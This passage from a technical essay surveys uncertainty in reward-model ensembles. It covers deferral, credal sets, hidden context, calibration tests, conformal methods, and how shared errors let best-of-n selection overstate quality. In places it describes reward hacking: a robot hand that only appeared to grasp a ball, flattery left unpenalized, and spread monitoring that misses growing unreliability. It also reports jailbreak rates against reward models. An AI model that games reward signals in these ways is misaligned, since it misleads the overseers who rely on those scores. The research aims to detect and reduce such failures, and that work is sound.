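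Deferral is more attractive in both settings when review is fast and inexpensive. A stronger language model that answers in seconds can make deferral worthwhile for thousands of training comparisons that no developer would ask people to review. The decision to defer must still account for the stronger model's mistakes, and a judge that shares the ensemble's errors is not worth consulting even if it is free.

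### Penalizing in training and abstaining in use

A developer can combine the methods by penalizing spread during training and abstaining only after deployment, when the threshold is easy to change. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained to abstain with a fixed penalty for errors generally needs retraining if errors become more or less serious.

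However, the two parts can interfere with each other. With λ = 0.5 and a KL weight of 0.1, training makes A 24 times as likely as B, as calculated earlier. The system will then seldom propose B, so a reviewer will rarely get to approve it. At p = 0.8, the system gives up an option worth 1.5, after a deduction for asking, for one worth 1.0. A penalty below 0.28 would leave B ahead of A. It therefore makes sense to use a weaker penalty when a reviewer is available than when the penalty is the only defence.

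Using the same ensemble for the penalty and the abstention test creates another problem. A policy penalized for the members' disagreement will mostly produce responses on which they agree, so low spread is no longer much evidence of quality. The developer should keep at least one reward model out of the policy's training and use it only in the abstention test. A model from a different pretraining run is best, because in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, models from the same run exposed only about half as much score inflation as models from other runs did.

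The trigger for abstention also needs reliable uncertainty estimates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cautions that judges adapted from general-purpose language models are often poor at reporting their own uncertainty. Mohamadi and colleagues consider a confidence threshold the natural choice when the model can check its answer well, which is often possible in mathematics but seldom in advice about a difficult personal decision.

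Some of the review budget should go to cases that did not trigger abstention. If 1 per cent of the answered cases contain a serious shared error that people can recognize, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The developer can then add these cases to the preference data, along with the deferred ones, and retrain the ensemble. Xu and colleagues suggested retraining on the uncertain pairs that their judge labels, but did not test it.

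## What a credal set over human values would have to contain

A developer may be unable to tell how much people value a response for four different reasons:

- There are too few comparisons.
- The comparisons could not settle the reward function even in unlimited number.
- People disagree with one another.
- The values are themselves indeterminate, so that neither of two responses is better and yet they are not equally good.

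A credal set over human values would have to allow for having too few comparisons, the limits of comparison data, disagreement among people, and indeterminate values. The spread of reward models trained on the same comparisons can express part of the uncertainty from having too few comparisons, but it reflects the limits of comparison data only haphazardly and does not show the other two.

### Sixty people out of a hundred

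Suppose 100 people compare responses a and b, and 60 of them choose a. The best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The standard error of the estimated share is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, so the share in the whole population could easily be from 50 to 70 per cent. With 10,000 people and the same split, the standard error is 0.0049 and the range is 59 to 61 per cent.

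If each member trains on its own random sample of the labels, the spread shrinks as the number of labels grows. The standard deviation of the members' reward gaps is about 0.2 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000. With 10,000 labels, every member's reward for a is about 0.4 higher than for b, so a spread penalty takes almost nothing off a's score, even though 40 per cent of people prefer b.

An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seed can fail to reflect even the uncertainty due to having few labels. Each member fits the same 60-to-40 split, so their spread on this pair may be close to zero with only 100 labels.

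The Bradley–Terry model can represent the 40 per cent only by shrinking the gap, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. It would learn the same gap of 0.405 if everybody thought *a* slightly better and often chose carelessly. *RewardUQ* (2026) explicitly states the underlying assumption that all the randomness is in the labels, so any uncertainty left in the reward model comes from ignorance.

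Real ensembles do not always converge so closely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* compared its ten heads on four sets of test prompts, and the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4 on each set. The paper attributes this to limited data and chance in training, and the arbitrary constants in the scores may account for some of it, but none of these causes is disagreement among people.

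A developer who cares about both ignorance and disagreement has to measure them separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ignorance by the spread across several value networks and disagreement by the spread across several people's ratings of the same action, then adjusts the action's score for both. The method assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of the two spreads. That assumption fails when the networks and the annotators all overrate the same action.

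### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what unlimited data could reveal about a reward function. It groups all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. If every function in a group leads to the same decision, the ambiguity is harmless for that decision. Otherwise, more data of the same kind will not resolve it.

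Bradley–Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This is harmless when a developer trains a policy on a single reward model, because the policy does not choose its prompts. But a developer with only one reviewer cannot use the scores to find out which of two dissatisfied users, who gave different prompts, got the worse answer.

Whether comparisons reveal the size of a difference depends on people making mistakes. Suppose that everyone ranks three responses in the order a, b, c and never errs. The true scores could be 1.5, 1 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. A policy that picks a or c with equal probability is worth 0.75 in the first case and 5 in the second, while one that always picks b is worth 1 in both, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine which policy is better. If people instead err as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, they choose b over a 38 per cent of the time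 in the first case and about once in 8,000 comparisons in the second, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove results of both kinds for sequential decisions, and stress that recovering the size of differences relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

The gap of 0.405 therefore measures how much better a is than b only if the people who chose b made errors of the assumed kind. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want to infer people's true preferences from their behaviour, but doubt that any model of how the two are related will ever be free of error. If the assumed relation is wrong, every member of the ensemble has the same bias, however many labels the developer collects.

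Harmless ambiguity can also become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and we know from the data only that the action is worth 2 on average. The first outcome might be worth 4 and the second 0, or the reverse. If the first outcome later becomes certain, the action could be worth either 4 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind, including expert demonstrations, leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities have changed. Comparisons of complete outcomes constrain the reward more. But an annotator who judges advice without learning what happened to the person who took it is still judging an average over possible outcomes.

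### Optimizing over every reward that fits

One response to this ambiguity is to keep all the reward functions consistent with the feedback, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the feasible set. They complain that most existing methods pick an arbitrary function from this set and treat it as the truth. Their own rule is to

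choose x to minimize the maximum, over all r in the feasible set, of L(r, x),

where L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward function. When x is a policy, the loss is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible under r. The rule is then minimax regret, which selected asking for review in the earlier example. Unlike the minimum score, it does not change when someone adds a constant to r.

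In one example, a person called Alice attaches values between 0 and 1 to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner receives six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, and has to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The reward functions that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary function in the set could be wrong by 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers, and that is probably more useful to know than the estimate.

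Lazzati and Metelli find the two ends of the range directly, by minimizing and maximizing the difference among reward functions that fit the feedback. Their guarantees require a convex problem with a limited number of states, so they don't cover reward models built on large neural networks. Their algorithm also has difficulty when people disagree, because it requires the chosen option in each comparison to score at least as high as the rejected one. If 60 people choose a and 40 choose b, the only reward functions that fit all 100 choices score a and b equally.

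### Why random seeds miss most of the feasible set

Reward models trained with different seeds are not an even sample of the feasible set. For example, suppose a reward model scores a response by adding its accuracy and its flattery, each multiplied by a weight, and the two responses in every training pair are equally flattering. The data then place no limit on the weight for flattery, so the feasible set includes functions that reward flattery heavily and functions that punish it.

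Training adjusts a weight only when this improves the fit, so the weight for flattery stays at its random starting value. Developers usually draw these values close to zero. If their standard deviation is 0.01, all five members will give flattery almost no weight and agree closely about flattering responses, even though the data contain no information about them. Many training methods also shrink unused weights, which brings the members even closer together.

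Deep ensembles are more complicated, but their members also cluster near the best fit. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as plausible if its likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best model's. For example, if a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has 82 per cent of that estimate's likelihood. The plausible set therefore contains the true value when α is 0.8 but not when α is 0.9. An ensemble whose members are all near 0.6 covers the plausible set poorly unless α is close to 1.

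Löhr and colleagues stop each member's training at a different likelihood. They also start the members far apart by adding a large constant to one of each classifier's outputs, which makes it almost certain of a particular label at first. This would not work for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because adding a constant to its only output does not change its predictions. The developer would instead have to vary the starting weights on features such as flattery, and would need some idea of which features matter.

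### Hidden context

Disagreement among people is a separate source of ambiguity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 0.1 points of utility by reading about the grant, while the remaining 20 per cent gain 5. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.92. But four in five users prefer an answer that leaves it out, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 points lower. If the low-income students gained only 0.1, mentioning the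 grant would reduce average utility by 0.06, but users would make the same choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many there are. If the developer compares all pairs of responses equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks each response by its Borda count, a voting score that here means its average probability of beating another response. This ranking matches the order of average utilities when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's utility, but not in general. Every member of an ensemble trained this way converges on the Borda ranking, so their agreement does not show that the ranking matches the order of average utilities.

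Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each response, given, for example, as a mean and a variance. The distribution represents hidden context, so it need not narrow as data accumulate. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The visible text explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for a model trained on helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for one trained on harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for a model trained on both.

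The distributions also helped against jailbreaks. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts. A model that estimated distributions and ranked responses by their 1st percentile did so for 13.4 per cent, though its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. When the same model ranked responses by their average utility, it did worse than the standard one, at 32.1 per cent. Caution about disagreement can therefore be useful even when ignorance is not the problem, at least when it protects an objection to harm.

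The variances are hard to pin down, however. If utilities are normally distributed, the probability that someone prefers a to b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. With both standard deviations at 1, a 60 per cent preference for a implies that its mean is 0.36 higher. With both at 10, the difference is 3.6. Fang and colleagues show that two extra yes-or-no labels for each response can settle the scale, for instance whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds for these are 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of the utilities are above 0 but only half are above 1, then the mean and the standard deviation must both be about 1.

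In experiments, this method improved both the reward models and the policies trained on them. But the extra labels came from a single score for each response, given by another reward model or a language model judge, so they contained no information about how people differ. Labels from many people could provide that information if those people all meant the same thing by "good".

### Members that stand for shares of people

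A more direct approach is to train the members to disagree as much as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) defines an ensemble as pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of members that prefer one response matches the share of people who do. If 60% of people prefer response *a* to response *b*, three of five members should score *a* higher, whereas all five do in a Bradley–Terry ensemble trained on plenty of data.

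A calibrated ensemble can be quite small. If one could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people exactly, the expected squared error in the share for any pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 members are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, however many responses there are. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it almost certainly does not exist. They therefore build the ensemble one member at a time, readjusting the members' weights after every step. The first member fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error.

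The experiments used ensembles of up to eight members, trained separately on four datasets with several votes per comparison. Ensembles of two to four members often had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward model. However, the comparison favours the ensembles, because it counts the single model as predicting that everybody prefers the response it scores higher, which gives an error of 0.16 on a 60-to-40 split. A Bradley–Terry model that predicted 60 per cent would have no error on that pair. The better evidence is that the members ranked responses differently. On MultiPref, where people often disagreed, the rank correlation between two members ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

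However, many populations can produce the same vote shares. Suppose that half of all people rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if a sixth of people held each of the six possible rankings. In the first population, b is nobody's favourite and nobody's last choice, while in the second a third of people like it best and a third like it least. A calibrated ensemble could match either population. If the developer goes by the lowest score, b may look like a safe compromise with one ensemble and no safer than a or c with another. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot distinguish such cases and that doing so would take richer questions, such as asking people to rank several responses.

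Allowing every weighting of these members, as one does when reading an ordinary ensemble as a credal set, would also be a mistake, because the evidence fixes the weights at 60 and 40 per cent. Training on the lowest score then protects whichever group likes a response least. This may be a fair way to treat a minority, but it is not a way of handling ignorance.

A credal set that distinguished ignorance from disagreement would contain possible populations. More labels would narrow the range of possible values for the share of people who prefer b, but each population would still contain a large minority who prefer it.

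### Choices without a better option

A single person's values can also conflict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. He might have found the choice just as hard even if he had known exactly what each option would achieve. A slightly better chance of being useful in the war might not have settled it either, in which case his options were not equally good by the small-improvement test described earlier.

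Two reward models can represent his situation. Suppose one scores joining at 2 and staying at 0, while the other scores joining at 0 and staying at 2. If joining becomes slightly better and both models raise its score by 0.1, they still rank the options differently. If both had scored each option at 1, the same improvement would make both score joining higher. A set of reward functions can therefore distinguish incomparable options from equal ones, which a single reward function cannot.

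Preference data rarely produce such members, because annotators usually have to choose one option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that they cannot report that two options are incomparable. Suppose annotators are torn between A and B and choose at random. They also choose at random between B and A⁺, a slightly better version of A, but 90 per cent choose A⁺ over A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. If each comparison is equally common, the best fit puts A⁺ 0.58 points above B, and B 0.58 points above A. It predicts that 64 per cent of people will choose A⁺ over B, when only half do. All the ensemble members make this same error, so the annotators' difficulty in choosing produces no disagreement among them.

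A pairwise-calibrated ensemble can come closer if half its members rank both versions of A above B and the other half rank both below. But the data would look the same if half the annotators firmly preferred both versions of A and the other half firmly preferred B. To distinguish annotators who are torn from annotators who disagree with each other, a developer could let them answer "neither is better, and they are not equal", or ask the same person to compare B with several improved versions of A.

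### Is there a true reward function?

A credal set is valid if it contains the true distribution, so a valid set over human values seems to require a truth about what people value, and philosophers disagree about whether such a truth exists.

The best reason to think that people's values are more than their recorded choices is that people make mistakes. The people who approved of the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball would presumably have changed their minds if they had seen it from another angle. If their values were just their recorded choices, their approval could not have been a mistake. On one popular account, you should value whatever a better informed and more reflective version of you would value. On this view, a credal set has a definite target, even though nobody can observe it.

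Critics reply that reflection need not lead to a single result. Sartre's student might decide to join after one series of conversations and to stay after another, without being mistaken either time. *On the limits of idealized values* takes the idealizing view seriously but concludes that it is poorly suited to providing an authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. This claim is about the values themselves, so if it is right, better data would not produce a single ranking. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on such choices also think the difficulty is in the values.

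A minority, the epistemicists, hold that one option is better and people do not know which. The small-improvement test does not refute them, because if the student thinks joining could be anywhere from two points better to two points worse than staying, an improvement of 0.1 will not settle which is better. The two opposed reward models describe this ignorance as well as they describe incomparability.

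Choices alone therefore cannot settle the dispute, and the answer may differ from task to task. We can reasonably assume that there is a fact about whether a robot is holding a ball or whether a summary is accurate. It is much less reasonable to assume that there is a fact about whether a frank answer is better than a gentle one.

If there is a true reward function, a credal set over human values should contain it and shrink as evidence accumulates. If there is no such function, the set should contain every permissible way of weighing the values involved, and it should not shrink to a single function no matter how much data is used.

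They also have different implications for deferral. A reviewer or a stronger judge can check whether a summary is accurate. But if none of the student's options is better than the others, neither can determine what he should do, so the system should leave that decision to him. When a choice affects several people, it may not be clear who should decide. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls such choices inherently political, because those involved have different interests and unequal power.

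## Testing whether the ensemble contains the true reward

Even where there is a fact about which response people would prefer, an ensemble's credal set may not contain it. The members' scores are not enough to test whether it does, because they can look the same whether the members are right or share a mistake. The test requires outside evidence that covers the responses optimization favours, such as human judgements that no member was trained on.

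### Shared and differing errors

Afrin and Shihab split each score into three parts. Once the members' scores are on a common scale, member i gives a response the score

rᵢ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bᵢ(x) + eᵢ(x, y),

where q is the true quality of the response, bᵢ is the member's remaining constant for the prompt, and eᵢ is its error on that particular response. The errors average zero over the candidate responses to a prompt, because any average error goes into the constant.

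Suppose that the developer has removed the constants, and that each error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part uᵢ of the member's own, all independent of one another. For k members,

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected spread = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k,

with spread measured by the variance of the members' scores. Averaging shrinks the members' own errors but leaves the shared error at full size. The spread depends only on the members' own errors.

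If five members have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, then Var(c) is 0.6 and Var(u) is 0.4. The average score has an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and the expected spread is 0.32. With independent errors, the error variance would be 0.2 and the expected spread 0.8. The correlated ensemble is much less accurate even though its members disagree less.

The average of m independent members would have an error variance of 1/m, so a variance of 0.68 makes these five members worth about 1.5 independent ones. In general, the effective number of members is

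k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The same formula gave Kohli's figure of about 2.2 independent judges for a panel of nine. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.7.

Correlated errors also make the true quality less likely to lie within the range of the scores. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors, the true quality lies between their lowest and highest scores for 94 per cent of responses. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, that share falls to about 60 per cent.

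### Why the scores cannot expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can never determine the size of the shared error. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the candidate responses to each prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error. Each score is then

(q + h) + bᵢ + (eᵢ − h) = q + bᵢ + eᵢ = rᵢ,

exactly as before. Anything that one can calculate from the scores is also the same, including the average, the spread and the ranking of the responses. But the error of the average score has changed by h. Since h can be as large as one likes, the same scores are compatible with no shared error and with an enormous one.

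Answer C from the earlier example has scores between 1.7 and 1.9, with a variance of 0.004. If its true value is 1.8, no member is wrong by more than 0.1. If its true value is −1, every member is wrong by at least 2.7, but the variance is the same. Likewise, when all the members of an ensemble favour lists, we cannot tell from their scores whether people like lists that much.

This result still holds with a larger ensemble or a more sophisticated measure of disagreement. One can add assumptions about how shared errors arise, as a method called CARE does when it estimates hidden influences on a panel of judges, but the conclusions are then only as reliable as those assumptions. The alternative is to measure quality another way.

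### How much selection can exploit

A shared error does the most harm when a system searches for high scores. Suppose that the average score's error has a variance of v and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab show that the winner of best-of-n then has an expected error of at most

√(2v log n).

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors. For any positive t, exp(t · largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t · error) over all n errors, and the expected value of that sum is at most n · exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the expected largest error by (log n)/t + tv/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 log n / v).

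For the five correlated members and n = 64, the bound is 2.4. It would be 1.3 if their errors were independent. Adding unlimited members with the correlation still at 0.6 would lower the bound only from 2.4 to 2.2. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound.

Actual overstatement is usually smaller, because the response with the largest error does not always win. If true quality is also normal, with a variance of 1 and no relation to the errors, the expected figures for the five correlated members are:

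| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 2.29 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 3.04 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.32 |

The spread stays at 0.32 because the members' errors are normal and equally correlated, which makes the members' average independent of their deviations from it. Selecting for a high average therefore does not change the expected deviations. A developer who monitored only the spread would not notice that the scores were becoming less reliable.

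Real ensembles may behave differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the members' disagreement did grow as a policy was trained on their average. Whether the spread gives any warning therefore has to be measured for each ensemble.

The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose the next candidates, provided that the errors, conditional on the earlier candidates and scores, are still centred on zero with equally light tails. Training a policy can easily violate this condition by moving it towards a kind of response that all the ensemble members overrate.

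### Imperfect measures of quality

Researchers often measure each member's error as its difference from a stronger judge's score. This overstates the error the members share, because the judge's own error enters every member's measured error equally and so looks like a shared error. For example, if the five-member average has an actual error variance of 0.68, and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with the members' errors, the average's measured error variance will be 0.68 + 0.5 = 1.18.

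Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion with two quality checks, called anchors. For each response, the developer subtracts each check's score from the average score and multiplies the two differences, then averages the products across responses. If the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors, the checks' errors cancel, leaving 0.68. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a single check gave estimates from 0.87 to 1.63 as its noise increased, while two checks gave 0.622 or 0.623 at every noise level.

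The method fails if the checks also make the ensemble's shared error c. This error then cancels out of every measured difference, and the estimate falls to 0.08, the part due to the members' individual errors. The ensemble would look excellent despite the shared error.

Two reward models from different companies are a poor choice of checks. Afrin and Shihab compared one built on Llama with one built on Mistral. Their rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to prefer opposite answers. Checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test of the final answer and a separate judge, are more likely to have unrelated errors.

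### An audit of five judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on real answers, using five reward models from three families. A language model with 360 million parameters generated 32 answers to each of 320 mathematics problems from GSM8K. An answer counted as good if its final number was correct. They tested all 31 possible combinations of the reward models on the same answers, reserving 120 of the problems for the final comparison.

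About 3 per cent of the answers were correct, and 41 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by the average of all five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the five models did individually, on average (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The ensemble's scores also overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. This is modest evidence that using several reward models helps.

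The ways of combining the reward models are much harder to tell apart. The average picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, the penalty for spread, and a rule that weights the members by the covariance of their errors each picked 13. CARE picked 11, and the best single reward model, chosen without looking at the test problems, picked 9. None of these rules was clearly better or worse than the average, but with so few correct answers, the audit could have missed a useful difference.

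They then tried to compute a certificate, an upper limit on the selection error that holds with a stated confidence. The estimated error variance was small, typically about 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers, the statistical margin added about 0.61. The resulting limit was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. They calculate that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 pairs.

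In an earlier audit with 200 test prompts, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That audit used another reward model as the reference, and its errors may have made the four seem more alike than they were. All these audits used generators that are small by present standards, and none used human judges, so they are more useful as a way to measure shared error than as estimates of how much a current ensemble has.

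### Calibration tests for credal sets

A different approach tests the credal set directly. Checking its validity would require the true probabilities for every input, which can't be determined from most datasets because they have only one label per input. It is easier to check calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, call a credal set calibrated if at least one weighted average of the members is calibrated. Their test runs as follows:

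1. Choose weights at random and mix the members' predictions with them.
2. Resample the test inputs, draw an artificial label for each from the mixture, and measure the mixture's calibration error on these labels. The mixture is correct by construction, so any error is due to chance.
3. Repeat the first two steps 100 times, and take the error that only 5 per cent of the runs exceed as the threshold.
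4. Search for the weights that give the smallest calibration error on the real labels. Reject the credal set if even this error is above the threshold.

The fourth step chooses the best weights using the same labels it tests on, so the test rejects too rarely. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, correct this by learning the weights on separate data. They also let the weights vary by input, since different members may be better on different inputs. A small neural network learns the weights by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty for miscalibration. The test then sets a threshold using artificial labels drawn from this one mixture, and compares the mixture's calibration error on the real labels with that threshold.

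On simulated data, the new test wrongly rejected calibrated sets about as often as its significance level allowed, whereas the old test usually rejected them less often. The new test sometimes rejected slightly too many because the network had not found the best weights. A rejection can therefore result from poorly chosen weights even when the set is calibrated, especially when there are few labels.

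Mortier and colleagues tested ten ensembles of ten networks each, eight on images and two on biological data. Nine passed a test that checked only the probability of the predicted label, but only four passed a test that checked the probability of every label. In one ensemble that passed the weaker test, replacing equal weights with the best-calibrated ones reduced the calibration error from 0.168 to 0.015 but lowered accuracy from 83 to 76 per cent.

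Jürgens and colleagues found that the result also depends on how one measures miscalibration. Their ensembles of ten separately trained networks passed on CIFAR-10, which has 10 kinds of image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100, they passed with one measure and failed with another. Learning the mixture's weights made a difference in simulations, but in all 24 comparisons on these real images, which included other kinds of ensemble, it gave the same result as the plain average.

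### Why passing is not enough

Every valid credal set is calibrated, so a set that is not calibrated cannot be valid, but a calibrated set may still be invalid. Jürgens and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, one of which always has the first label and the other always the second. The set has two members, one that always predicts the first label and one that always predicts the second. An equal mixture of them gives each label a probability of one half on every input. This mixture is calibrated because each label occurs half the time, even though its prediction is the same for both inputs.

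The test is even easier to pass with preference data. If the developer shows each pair of responses in random order, people will choose the first response half the time, so a model that always predicts one half is perfectly calibrated. An ensemble can pair any reward model r with a second member that gives every response the score −r. When the first member predicts a preference with probability p, the second predicts it with probability 1 − p, so their average is always one half and the ensemble passes the test whatever people prefer.

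When the weights can vary by input, the set passes the test if its members disagree about which response is better on every pair. A developer should therefore report how wide the set is along with the test result.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) scores a credal set by adding the distance between the correct label and the set's nearest corner to λ times a measure of the set's imprecision. Lower scores are better. For a choice between two responses, the imprecision measure is the width of the interval of probabilities times log 2. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore scores 0.69λ, and a definite prediction of one half scores 0.69. The two are equally good when λ = 1, but a smaller λ favours the interval, even though it excludes nothing.

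### Testing preference probabilities

To apply the calibration test to reward models, the developer first converts each member's score difference into a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models not trained with this formula need an extra step. For example, *WildReward* (2026) converts a score difference d into σ(a · d + b), with a and b fitted on half of the comparisons. It reports an average calibration error of 2.76 per cent on the other half.

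For any pair of responses, the credal set is the interval between the ensemble members' lowest and highest probabilities. The developer learns the weights on one set of comparisons and runs the test on another. Because there are only two responses to choose from, the weaker and stronger kinds of multi-class calibration are mostly equivalent, which makes the test simpler than it is for images.

Suppose optimization produces answers like C, and the developer has people compare 400 of them with ordinary answers like A. As calculated earlier, the members' probabilities that a person prefers C range from 0.67 to 0.71. Under every mixture, the expected number of choices for C is therefore at least 268, with a standard deviation of about 9. If people choose C only 200 times, no weighting of the members can explain the result, and the test rejects the credal set. The members share an error that the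 spread among them does not reveal. For B against A, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.75, so almost any result would pass.

A literature search in December 2026 found nobody who had run either version of the test on reward models. The closest work is *RewardUQ*, which measures the calibration of upper and lower bounds on preference probabilities. It penalizes a lower bound that is above the observed frequency and an upper bound that is below it. Reversing the order of a pair turns a lower bound into an upper bound, so a single score covers both kinds of error. The interval from 0 to 1 also gets a perfect score. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of individual reward models on a standard benchmark, but not the calibration of sets of models.

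Results on benchmark responses may not carry over to the responses of a trained policy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate, partway through a solution, how likely it is to reach the correct answer. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solution or the problems were harder. A reward model that is well calibrated for one policy can therefore be badly calibrated for another.

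### Conformal methods

A developer can widen a credal set until it contains the truth often enough, instead of testing it as it stands. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) introduced a way to do this with held-out inputs that many people have labelled. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a version that starts from a single model's predictions and measures how far each one is from the share of annotators who actually chose each label. The distances determine a radius, and the credal set for a new input contains every distribution within that radius of the model's prediction.

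For preferences, the distance is the difference between the predicted and the actual share. Suppose the developer has 99 held-out pairs with many votes each and wants the set to contain the true share 90 per cent of the time. The radius is then the 90th smallest distance. If a new pair comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it is at least 90 per cent likely to fall within the radius. If the radius is 0.15, a prediction of 0.70 becomes an interval from 0.55 to 0.85.

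The method worked as intended on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, where sets with target rates of 90, 80 and 70 per cent contained the annotators' distribution at those rates. But the sets were much less informative at the 90 per cent target than at 80 per cent. A list of labels that was 90 per cent likely to include the right one under every distribution in the set needed 6.6 of the 10 labels on average at the 90 per cent target, and 1.7 at the 80 per cent target.

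Javanmardi and colleagues also examined the convex hulls of ordinary ensembles. From each hull they built a list of labels that would include the right one with a probability of at least 90 per cent if the hull contained the annotators' distribution. Measured against that distribution, the lists reached 90 per cent for 52 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, 61 per cent of the sentence pairs in a language dataset, and 33 per cent of the scans in a medical one. The hulls must therefore have missed the annotators' distribution for at least 48, 39 and 67 per cent of the inputs, respectively. Most of these failures were not apparent from the average over all inputs, where the lists still included the right label 81 to 90 per cent of the time.

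Calibrating the lists on held-out inputs with many labels raised the success rates to between 90 and 94 per cent. With one label per input, the rates were 52, 90 and 77 per cent, so the extra labels made no difference on CIFAR-10. A developer who can afford 2,500 votes may do better to collect 25 votes on each of 100 pairs than one vote on each of 2,500, at least for setting a radius. Even with 25 votes per pair, each share has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, which makes the radius somewhat larger than necessary.

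The conformal guarantee has two weaknesses against overoptimization. It holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a radius set on ordinary responses does not apply to responses selected by best-of-64. It also allows the set to miss the true reward in a chosen share of cases. If shared errors like C make up 5 per cent of the held-out pairs, a set with 90 per cent target coverage can miss all of them and still meet its guarantee.

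### A working audit

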